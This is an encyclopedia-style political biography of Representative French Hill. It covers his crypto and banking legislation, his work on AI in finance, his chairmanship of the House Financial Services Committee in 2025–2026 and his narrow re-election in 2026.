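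The House passed FIT21 on 22 May 2024 by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour and three Republicans against. The Biden administration opposed the bill but did not threaten a veto.

SEC chairman Gary Gensler warned that the bill would put investors at "immeasurable risk". He objected most to letting issuers certify for themselves that a blockchain was legally decentralised, which the SEC would have 60 days to challenge. He said that more than 16,000 tokens existed and the agency could not review many of them in time. He also feared that sellers of ordinary securities would put them on a blockchain to escape stricter rules. Moving tokens to the CFTC was a further concern because the CFTC had about 700 staff, compared with about 5,000 at the SEC.

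Hill and the other sponsors replied that investors were already at risk because Congress had not acted. FIT21 required issuers to publish information about their projects, and platforms to register, keep customers' money separate from their own and limit conflicts of interest. Sponsors often cited FTX, an exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after using billions of dollars of its customers' money. Separating customer funds would address that kind of abuse, but FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, where a US registration rule might not have applied.

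FIT21's sponsors had the better argument about the gap in supervision of trading platforms. Gensler's objection to the deadline was also sound, since an overworked regulator would lose cases by missing it. The Senate never voted on FIT21, and Hill returned to the issue in 2025 with the CLARITY Act.

### The Working Group on Artificial Intelligence

In January 2024, committee chairman Patrick McHenry and ranking member Maxine Waters set up a working group of six Republicans and six Democrats to study artificial intelligence in finance and housing. Hill led it with Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat and the ranking member of Hill's subcommittee, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2024).

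The group held six roundtables between January and May. The first two were with federal agencies, including the Fed, the SEC, the CFPB and the housing department. At the others, members heard from banks, a credit union, a stock exchange, a mortgage lender, a debt collector, technology suppliers and consumer and civil rights advocates.

Many firms had used machine learning for a decade or more, mostly to analyse data, detect fraud and assess borrowers. They were more cautious with generative AI, which produces text and images, and generally used it for internal work because it made errors they could not always explain. CFPB officials said a lender that could not explain why its AI had led to an adverse credit decision would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

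Fed officials worried about a "monoculture of models", in which many institutions rely on the same few suppliers and make the same mistakes at the same time. Small banks could rarely build their own systems, so they depended on outside suppliers whose models they might not understand.

One lender said AI underwriting let it approve 40 percent more loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than traditional credit scores would have. Another firm said its system detected 94 percent of faked voices. The House Financial Services Committee staff published these figures without naming the companies or explaining how the companies' results were measured, so the figures are best read as claims by firms with an interest in wider use of AI.

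The staff report, published in July 2024, concluded that the committee should take a leading role in overseeing AI in finance and housing, and that regulators should enforce existing laws, including those against discrimination, and look for gaps in them. It also recommended giving regulators suitable tools, considering changes to data privacy law, studying the effects on jobs and maintaining US leadership in AI. These conclusions were broad enough for both parties to accept. The staff did not propose a bill, and their most specific idea was to explore whether each financial regulator should have a chief AI officer.

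Hill was also one of the 12 Republicans on the House's separate 24-member bipartisan task force on AI (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024).

### Moderate or reliable conservative?

Goodman and Mueller (2024) described Hill as "a moderate" in *House GOP taps French Hill to chair Financial Services*. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas calls him "a reliable conservative vote" and a loyal supporter of Donald Trump. His policy votes support the encyclopedia's description. He backed Trump's position about 97 percent of the time in Trump's first term, and voted for the 2017 tax cuts and the repeal of the Affordable Care Act. By October 2021, he had voted with President Biden's stated position 12.5 percent of the time.

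Such scores exaggerate loyalty somewhat, because party leaders mostly schedule bills that their members already support, and high scores were normal among House Republicans. His choices when the party split are more informative. After the 2020 election, 126 House Republicans signed a brief supporting a Texas lawsuit to overturn the results in four states, but Hill did not. On 6–7 January 2021 he voted to accept the results from Arizona and Pennsylvania, while 121 Republicans objected to Arizona's and 138 to Pennsylvania's. That May, 35 Republicans, including Hill, voted for an independent commission to investigate the attack on the Capitol, and 175 voted against it.

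Hill was a conventional conservative on taxes, health care and regulation. He broke with most of his party over the 2020 election and its aftermath, but voted against impeaching Trump a week after the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

Hill had some reason to be careful in his district. After winning by 21 points in 2016, he beat Clarke Tucker by only 52.1 percent to 45.8 in 2018 and Joyce Elliott by 55.4 to 44.6 in 2020. National Democrats targeted the seat both times. Arkansas Republicans then redrew the map, moving heavily African American parts of Pulaski County, which includes Little Rock, into two other districts. In the 2022 primary, Hill won 58.5 percent against Conrad Reynolds, his 2014 opponent, who ran to his right. He won 60 percent in that year's general election and 58.9 percent in 2024. The new map explains only part of the improvement, because 2022 was also a better year for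 Republicans nationally than 2018 or 2020.

### The contest for the chairmanship

McHenry did not run again in 2024, and four Republicans ran to replace him as chairman: Hill, Andy Barr of Kentucky, Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma. Hill had served the shortest time in the House of the four. Lucas had arrived in 1994 and had already chaired two other committees.

Hill based his case for the chairmanship on his experience before and in Congress. He had run a bank, worked at the Treasury and been on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. As vice chairman of the House committee and head of its digital assets subcommittee, he had helped get FIT21 through the House with Democratic votes. He also offered a plan to "Make Community Banking Great Again", which applied Trump's slogan to his long-standing interest in small banks.

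The candidates presented their cases to the Republican steering panel on 12 December. Hill had been elected to the panel for the previous two years. He won its endorsement, according to three people who described the vote to Goodman and Mueller. The panel did not publish its reasons, so it is unclear how much his experience counted. The full Republican conference ratified the choice, and Hill became chairman in January 2025.

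## Chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, 2025–2026

Hill became chairman in January 2025 with a plan called "Make Community Banking Great Again". By December 2026 only a small part of it was law. The House had passed a much larger part in July 2026, but it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. His wider proposals to restrain the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes and enforces consumer rules for banks and lenders, had little chance once Democrats won the House. Hill did better on housing and stablecoins, where many Democrats voted with him.

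### The community banking plan

Hill published his "Make Community Banking Great Again" plan in November 2024, while competing for the chairmanship. He pointed out that the committee "has not had a former banker hold the gavel in over a century", according to Banking Dive. He wanted lighter rules for community banks, easier ways for them to raise capital and work with financial technology companies, and changes to how regulators deal with failed banks, according to American Banker's *French Hill Lays Out 'Make Community Banking Great Again' Plan* (2024). CU Times (2024) reported that he also wanted to raise the $10 billion asset threshold above which the CFPB supervises a bank.

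The plan first addressed the closing of customers' accounts. In *Rep. French Hill’s Banking Principles*, Hill argued that regulators should not be able to order a bank to drop a customer without a material reason. He cited Operation Choke Point, an Obama-era programme that scrutinised banks' dealings with payday lenders and other businesses, and said the Biden administration had continued the practice against firearms and digital asset companies. Trump addressed the complaint in an August 2025 executive order, which a later president can revoke.

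The plan's other main subject was new banks. About 130 opened each year from 2000 to 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* (2026), and far fewer have opened since. Hill blamed much of the decline on capital requirements. A bank with $9 million of capital can hold $100 million of assets if the minimum ratio of capital to assets is 9 percent, and $120 million if it is 7.5 percent. A lower minimum makes it cheaper to start a bank but leaves less money to absorb losses, which matters more at a new bank because it has no past profits to draw on. Low interest rates in the 2010s also contributed to the decline by reducing what small lenders could earn, and no change in capital rules would have fixed that.

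Hill put most of the plan into the Main Street Capital Access Act, H.R. 6955, which he introduced in January 2026 with Andy Barr, the Kentucky Republican he had beaten for the chairmanship. The original version gave new banks three years to meet the full capital requirements and cut one capital ratio for rural community banks to 7.5 percent, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section*. The bill also made it easier for banks to challenge examiners' findings and required one member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board to have experience with small banks, according to the community bankers' trade group ICBA (2026).

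All 29 of the bill's original cosponsors were Republicans, and the committee approved it in March by 26 votes to 16. Williams (2026) reported in *Bank deregulation package inches toward House floor* that committee aides made technical changes before the House vote, hoping to win over a few more Democrats. The House passed the bill on 21 July by 270 to 155, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Barr and Hill’s Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate* (2026). Republicans had won only 220 seats in 2024, so at least about 50 Democrats must have supported it. Williams (2026) noted in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* that the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, with little time left before the election. It will die if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

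One part of the plan did become law in the housing act of July 2026, which created a two-year pilot programme that lets new banks meet federal capital requirements gradually. The later version of H.R. 6955 would make the programme permanent unless the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly found that it had seriously harmed the banks' safety, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026). A single regulator could therefore keep the programme going over the objections of the other two.

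The plan invites the criticism that Hill is too close to his old industry. The American Bankers Association told the committee in February 2025 that many of his principles "align closely with our policy priorities", and it had sent him detailed comments on them (ABA (2025)). Hill answers that he has run a community bank and has seen small lenders struggle under rules designed for the largest ones. His views predate his political career, since he was working on regulatory relief for banks in the White House in 1991. The lobby therefore probably did not talk him into them, but this does not make the bankers' case any stronger. Industry money also goes to both parties on this committee. The largest contributors to Maxine Waters, its senior Democrat, include employees of the asset manager BlackRock, the credit unions' trade group and the insurer Aflac, according to Roll Call's *‘Tough road’ seen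 for Waters’ rivals at Financial Services* (2026).

### Housing and deposit insurance

Hill's largest bipartisan success was the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which he introduced in December 2025 with Waters as the lead cosponsor (Ripon Advance, *Hill cheers passage of bipartisan 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, 2026). The Senate passed the final version in June 2026 by 85 votes to 5 (Williams, *Housing bill sails through Senate, cruising toward passage*, 2026), and the House followed by 358 to 32 (Williams, *Housing bill passes House, goes to Trump's desk*, 2026). Trump neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law on 11 July.

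The act rests on the view that homes cost too much because builders put up too few of them. It exempts some construction and renovation from environmental review and raises the limits on federally insured mortgages for apartment buildings. According to Ripon Advance's *Hill’s bipartisan, bicameral housing expansion package becomes law* (2026), it also lets households with somewhat higher incomes benefit from a federal grant programme for affordable housing. These changes should help slightly, but cities and counties control most zoning, and the act's planning grants cannot make them allow more building. Waters wants to follow the act with much more federal spending on housing, which Republicans are less likely to support.

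The two might also cooperate on deposit insurance. The government insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account. Businesses often keep more than that, and in a panic they may move it to the largest banks, which they expect the government to rescue. H.R. 6955 would ease the limits on reciprocal deposits, which let banks divide a large deposit among themselves so that all of it is insured. In American Banker's *Q&A* (2026), published after the election, Waters named deposit insurance reform as a possible area of bipartisan work.

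### The GENIUS Act

Hill's committee approved its own stablecoin bill, the STABLE Act, in April 2025. The House instead passed the Senate's bill, the GENIUS Act, which Hill helped to get through the chamber. The vote was 308 to 122, and the House left the text unchanged so that the bill could go straight to the president. Trump signed it on 18 July 2025, making it the first major federal law on stablecoins.

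Its main rules are these:

- An issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens. The reserves can be cash, bank deposits, Treasury debt with 93 days or less left to run, or a few similar assets.
- It must publish the make-up of its reserves every month, and an accounting firm must examine the report.
- Only approved companies can issue stablecoins in the United States: subsidiaries of banks and credit unions, nonbanks with a federal licence, and nonbanks with a state licence.
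- An issuer cannot pay interest to people who hold its tokens.

The committee's 2023 bill had been held up by a dispute over state regulators, which the third rule settled. A state can supervise an issuer with up to $10 billion of tokens outstanding if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones. Larger issuers generally come under federal supervision.

The reserve rule makes a run less likely because an issuer can sell short-term Treasury debt quickly and at a predictable price. Issuers can still keep reserves in bank deposits, though regulators can limit how much, so the rule does not remove the risk that hit USD Coin in 2023.

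Banks cared most about the ban on interest. They lend out much of the money customers deposit, so customers who move their savings into stablecoins leave them with less to lend. The ban covers issuers, but it doesn't clearly stop a crypto exchange from paying "rewards" to customers who hold stablecoins on the exchange. Banks called this a loophole and asked Congress to close it. Crypto companies replied that banks were trying to avoid competition that would earn savers more.

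Both sides had a point, and the dispute put two of Hill's goals, promoting stablecoins and helping community banks, in conflict. Community banks rely heavily on local deposits and have fewer other ways to fund loans than large banks do. A law that helped stablecoins grow by allowing interest payments to savers could therefore hurt the banks his plan was supposed to help. Waters sided with the banks in her American Banker interview, saying that interest on stablecoins "just doesn't work right" for them, especially the small ones.

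### The CLARITY Act

Hill introduced the CLARITY Act, the successor to FIT21, in May 2025. Like FIT21, it would divide oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the CFTC, and require trading platforms, brokers and dealers to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Oversight of a token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain qualified as "mature", which roughly means that no person or group controls it. The bill would exempt some decentralised finance services from certain requirements, according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Amendment. The House passed the bill on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. Seventy-eight Democrats voted for it, seven more than had voted for FIT21.

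Many other Democrats objected to the Trump family's crypto businesses. Trump had launched a memecoin (a token with no purpose beyond trading and publicity) days before his inauguration, and his family's company World Liberty Financial issued a stablecoin. Democrats argued that the president would sign laws and appoint regulators that affected his family's income, and they wanted the legislation to forbid such businesses.

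In May 2025 Waters used a procedural objection to block a joint hearing on digital assets with the Agriculture Committee, so Republicans held a roundtable instead. According to the House Financial Services Committee, Hill replied that "279 Members showed that they do not support the status quo" when they voted for FIT21, and that consumers were at risk without federal rules. That is a fair argument for passing a law, but it does not address the complaint about conflicts of interest. Congress could have used the same bill to regulate trading platforms and bar officials from profiting.

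The Senate spent more than a year on its own version. Heltman (2026), in *HFSC Chair Hill optimistic about crypto bill's passage*, reported that Hill was optimistic in June 2026 that senators would find a compromise that Trump would sign, with some details left to regulators. Senate Republicans released a 635-page text on 13 September as a final offer to Democrats. According to Ng (2026), in *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, it included new ethics rules, which Trump supported, on officials' involvement with digital assets, and revised stablecoin provisions.

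The offer failed. On 15 September a motion to limit debate on whether to take up the bill won 49 votes, with 50 against, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). It needed 60, so even if all 53 Republicans had voted for it, seven Democrats would have had to join them. Because senators never voted on the individual provisions, the result doesn't show whether the bill lost the most support over ethics, stablecoin interest or something else.

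The bill was still pending in mid-November, when *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) assessed its chances. If it fails this year, its supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the crypto industry, is next in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee.

### Consumer rules and company ownership

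Hill sponsored the House version of a resolution to repeal the CFPB's limit on overdraft fees, which banks charge when a customer spends more than an account holds. The Biden-era rule let banks with more than $10 billion in assets charge $5, charge enough to cover their costs, or charge more if they followed the disclosure rules for loans. The CFPB estimated that the rule would save customers about $5 billion a year. Hill called it a government price cap, and opponents of the rule warned that banks would stop covering overdrafts for poorer customers.

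Trump signed the repeal in May 2025, before the rule took effect. Congress used a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and stops the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. The repeal mainly benefited large banks and did little directly for community banks, which the rule had exempted.

Hill also supported ending a disclosure requirement for shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, so that investigators could trace money laundering. Small businesses complained about the paperwork and the penalties for mistakes. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. This made the requirement much less useful, because a criminal can form a company in an American state. The exemption was a Treasury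 rule, so a future administration could reverse it.

In September 2026, Hill and Barr proposed making the CFPB depend on Congress for its budget and reducing several of its powers, according to *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package* (Heltman, 2026). The agency gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which protects it from annual budget fights. Hill's side sees this arrangement as a lack of accountability, while Democrats see it as protection from the industry's lobbying. In the tax and spending law of July 2025, Congress had already cut the maximum the agency could draw by almost half.

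The Trump administration did more to weaken the CFPB than Hill's legislation did. Since February 2025 the agency had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations, dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases and started only one new case. Its staff fell by 40 percent. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026) took these figures from a report by the nonpartisan Government Accountability Office. The Democrats had requested the report and chose which findings to highlight.

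### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence was a small part of Hill's chairmanship. The committee added it to the name of the digital assets subcommittee, which Hill had led before Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican. In July 2025 Hill introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, H.R. 4801, which followed his work on the 2024 AI working group.

The bill would have each financial regulator set up a programme for supervised tests. A bank or other regulated firm would describe an AI project, name the rules blocking it and propose another way to meet their purpose. If the regulator approved, it would not enforce those rules against the project during the test. Regulators would learn how the systems behaved before writing permanent rules, but customers in a test could lose protections they would normally have, so the bill's value would depend on how carefully regulators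 chose the projects. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

By late 2026 bank cybersecurity had become a more urgent concern. Waters told American Banker in November that intruders had "basically invaded" banks and that she wanted the committee to examine how to protect them. She also planned to look at the use of AI in finance.

### The 2026 election

Hill nearly lost his seat. His opponent was Chris Jones, the Democratic nominee for governor in 2022. The race was still undecided the day after the vote, when Arkansas's three other Republican congressmen had already won easily, according to Platt (2026), in *Republicans hold onto 3 of Arkansas’ 4 US House seats*. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders signed the official proclamation of the results on 24 November, Newsroom America reported. Hill had 127,649 votes and Jones 123,567, a difference of 4,082:

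4,082 ÷ 251,216 ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points

Hill's share fell from 58.9 percent in 2024 to 50.8 percent. The other three Republicans each won about 65 percent.

Democrats blamed gerrymandering for Jones's loss, Red River Radio reported. They had reason to, because the 2022 map had moved mostly Democratic areas out of the district. Jones would have won if the old boundaries had given him a net gain of 4,083 votes. Such a small shift is plausible, but confirming it would require precinct results from the areas that left the district and those that joined it.

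Republicans did much worse nationally. Democrats gained at least 40 House seats, according to *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. Committee seats usually follow each party's share of the House, so Republicans will lose members on Financial Services as well as the chair.

Hill could remain the committee's senior Republican. The party's rules generally limit a member to three terms as chairman or ranking member, and he has served one. As ranking member he could still negotiate with Democrats and offer amendments, but he would no longer set the agenda. K&L Gates expected both parties to make many of their committee decisions informally before the new Congress met in January.

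The Democrats had not settled who would lead them on the committee either. Waters, who is 88, was still asking colleagues to let her chair it for two final years, according to Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (2026). Her challenger, Sean Casten of Illinois, who is 54 and founded a clean-energy company, wanted the committee to pay more attention to the financial risks of climate change. *Jeffries neutral in Financial Services Committee clash* (Wu and Mueller, 2026) reported in October that Democratic leaders were staying neutral. Waters was the favourite, with the support of the Congressional Black Caucus and most of the committee's Democrats.

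The choice matters to Hill because he and Waters have passed a major law together. She would still oppose him on the CFPB, and she has promised to correct what she called "extraordinary deregulation". But Hill would have a chairwoman who already wants to work with Republicans on housing and deposit insurance.
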